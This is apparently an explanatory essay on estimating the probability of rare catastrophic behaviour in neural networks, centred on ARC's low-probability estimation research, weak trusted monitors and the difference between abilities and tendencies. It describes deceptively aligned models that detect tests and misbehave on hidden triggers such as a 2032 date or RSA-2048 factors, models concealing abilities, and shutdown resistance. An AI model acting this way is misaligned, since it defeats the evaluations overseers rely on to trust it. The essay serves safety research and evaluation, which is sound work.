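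The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works even when a model is hiding its behavior on purpose. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a deceptively aligned model, one with harmful aims that behaves well in training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model has to judge whether it is being tested. Even if its judgment is good, it will probably make occasional mistakes, so it has a small chance of acting harmfully during a test. A harmless model should have a far smaller chance, because complicated catastrophes do not happen by accident. A rough estimate of this probability would be enough to tell the two apart, but the mistakes may be too rare for anyone to find an example.

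In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton describes a model that behaves perfectly until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behavior in an ordinary test, someone would have to write documents that convincingly seem to come from 2032. A capable model might detect details that look wrong, such as the president's name. Hilton suggests randomizing these details, so that some combination might be convincing even if the testers don't know which. An algorithm could then examine the model's internals. It might find three neurons that each respond to one clue, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once.

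We can estimate the probability of an event too rare to sample by multiplying the probabilities of its independent parts, as when Wu and Hilton recombined activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About 3 million samples are then enough to estimate the catastrophe's probability of 1 in 10^18.

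The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a long-term aim of rejecting ordinary testing's assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, as one of its researchers explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Suppose a program accepts 2^30 possible inputs, about a billion, and fails on all 100 that a tester tries. A tester who extrapolated from this sample would conclude that the program always fails. If an analysis of the program's structure gave no reason to expect any failures, an estimator that followed ARC's approach would count only the 100 known failures and put the rate at about 1 in 10.7 million. That estimate would change only if further analysis revealed a structural reason for the failures. Likewise, the estimator would not treat 100 clean answers as evidence that the rest will be clean.

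### The obstacles to ARC's approach

The method needs a catastrophe detector, a program that recognizes harmful actions. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one. The estimates could separate deceptive models from harmless ones if the weaker system has even a small chance of recognizing each kind of catastrophe, but not if the stronger system could take harmful actions that the weaker one would never recognize. False alarms are also a problem if they are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

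Testers must also choose a distribution of inputs that includes the dangerous ones. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts in the essay *Low Probability Estimation* that this is feasible. A model could behave safely until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody could factor when researchers proposed the example. Any distribution that testers could write would give the correct factors an extremely low probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehavior would make the model look safe. ARC acknowledges that a deceptive model may be able to recognize an opportunity that testers cannot reproduce, and hopes to include the model's own information about future inputs in the estimate.

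How often a rare behavior occurs can also depend on correlations between properties of real queries. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 1 in 5,000 prompts. All three appear together in 1 in 125 billion prompts if they are independent, but in 1 in 5,000 if they always occur together. Matolcsi points out that examining the model may not reveal this correlation, because it is a fact about the prompts.

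Estimating such probabilities accurately is also at least NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. ARC hopes that rough estimates will be enough. It considers its early approach, which models a network one layer at a time, fundamentally flawed because it misses how the layers are related. For example, if two layers compute the same complicated yes-or-no result and a third checks whether they match, the answer is always yes, but the layer-by-layer method can treat the two results as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

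So far, practical results are limited. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling beat the methods based on activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later developed an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors under 30% for some probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, using about as much computation as N samples would take. But ARC has not yet extended the algorithm to trained networks. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, even matching sampling would be a major research breakthrough on a trained model with 432 parameters, compared with about 7 billion in Llama-2-7B.

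ARC explains well why sampling may fail against deliberate deception, but its alternative to sampling does not yet work on any language model that people use. Tools that look for traces of particular triggers may help sooner, although they do not estimate how often a trigger will occur.

### Abilities and tendencies

The mathematics of repeated attempts is the same for abilities as for harms, so a correct solution and a harmful output with the same chance on each attempt are equally likely to appear at least once. One correct proof, checked by a computer, shows that the model can prove the theorem, even if many other attempts failed. But harmless outputs can't show that a model has no tendency to cause harm, however many there are, because the next query may contain a condition that the earlier ones lacked.

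Part of this contrast comes from comparing proof that a model has an ability with proof that it lacks a tendency. One harmful output is enough to prove that a model sometimes causes harm, and no number of failed attempts proves that it cannot design a weapon. Models can also conceal abilities during tests. Developers therefore face much the same problem in ruling out a dangerous ability as in ruling out a harmful tendency.

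On this view, the difference is one of degree, and developers rarely need proof that a behavior is absent. If 3 million queries without a failure limit the failure rate to one in a million, the chance of any failure in 1,000 more queries of the same kind is at most about 0.1%, which may be low enough for a small deployment.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues even describe abilities and tendencies with related formulas. For an ability, the chance of success on a task is

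1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a controls how sharply the chance rises. For a tendency, they multiply this by a second curve that falls when θ gets too high, since too much caution can be as harmful as too little. Without an upper limit, the formula for a tendency becomes the one for an ability.

Assuming that more ability never hurts performance, success on a hard task suggests success on easier tasks of the same kind. A tendency, however, may affect one task and leave a similar one untouched. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A test that always put $200 in the blue pot could therefore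 give a mildly biased model a perfect score.

Testers can also try harder to elicit an ability, with better instructions, more attempts or extra training. If the model still fails, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability, provided it is not underperforming on purpose. But trying harder to elicit a tendency may change the tendency itself. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a setting designed to make a model resist shutdown may show only that people can manipulate the model into almost any behavior. Jones and colleagues note that a search for failures can find some that are too rare to occur in use, and miss others because it varies the wrong part of the input.

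How much the difference matters depends on what triggers the failure. If the trigger is an uncommon topic or wording, a larger sample of real queries will eventually include it, so ruling out a tendency is like ruling out an ability but takes more samples. If the model misbehaves only when it classifies a conversation as very unlikely to be a test, a larger sample may never include the trigger, so a million answers without a failure may be no more informative than a thousand.
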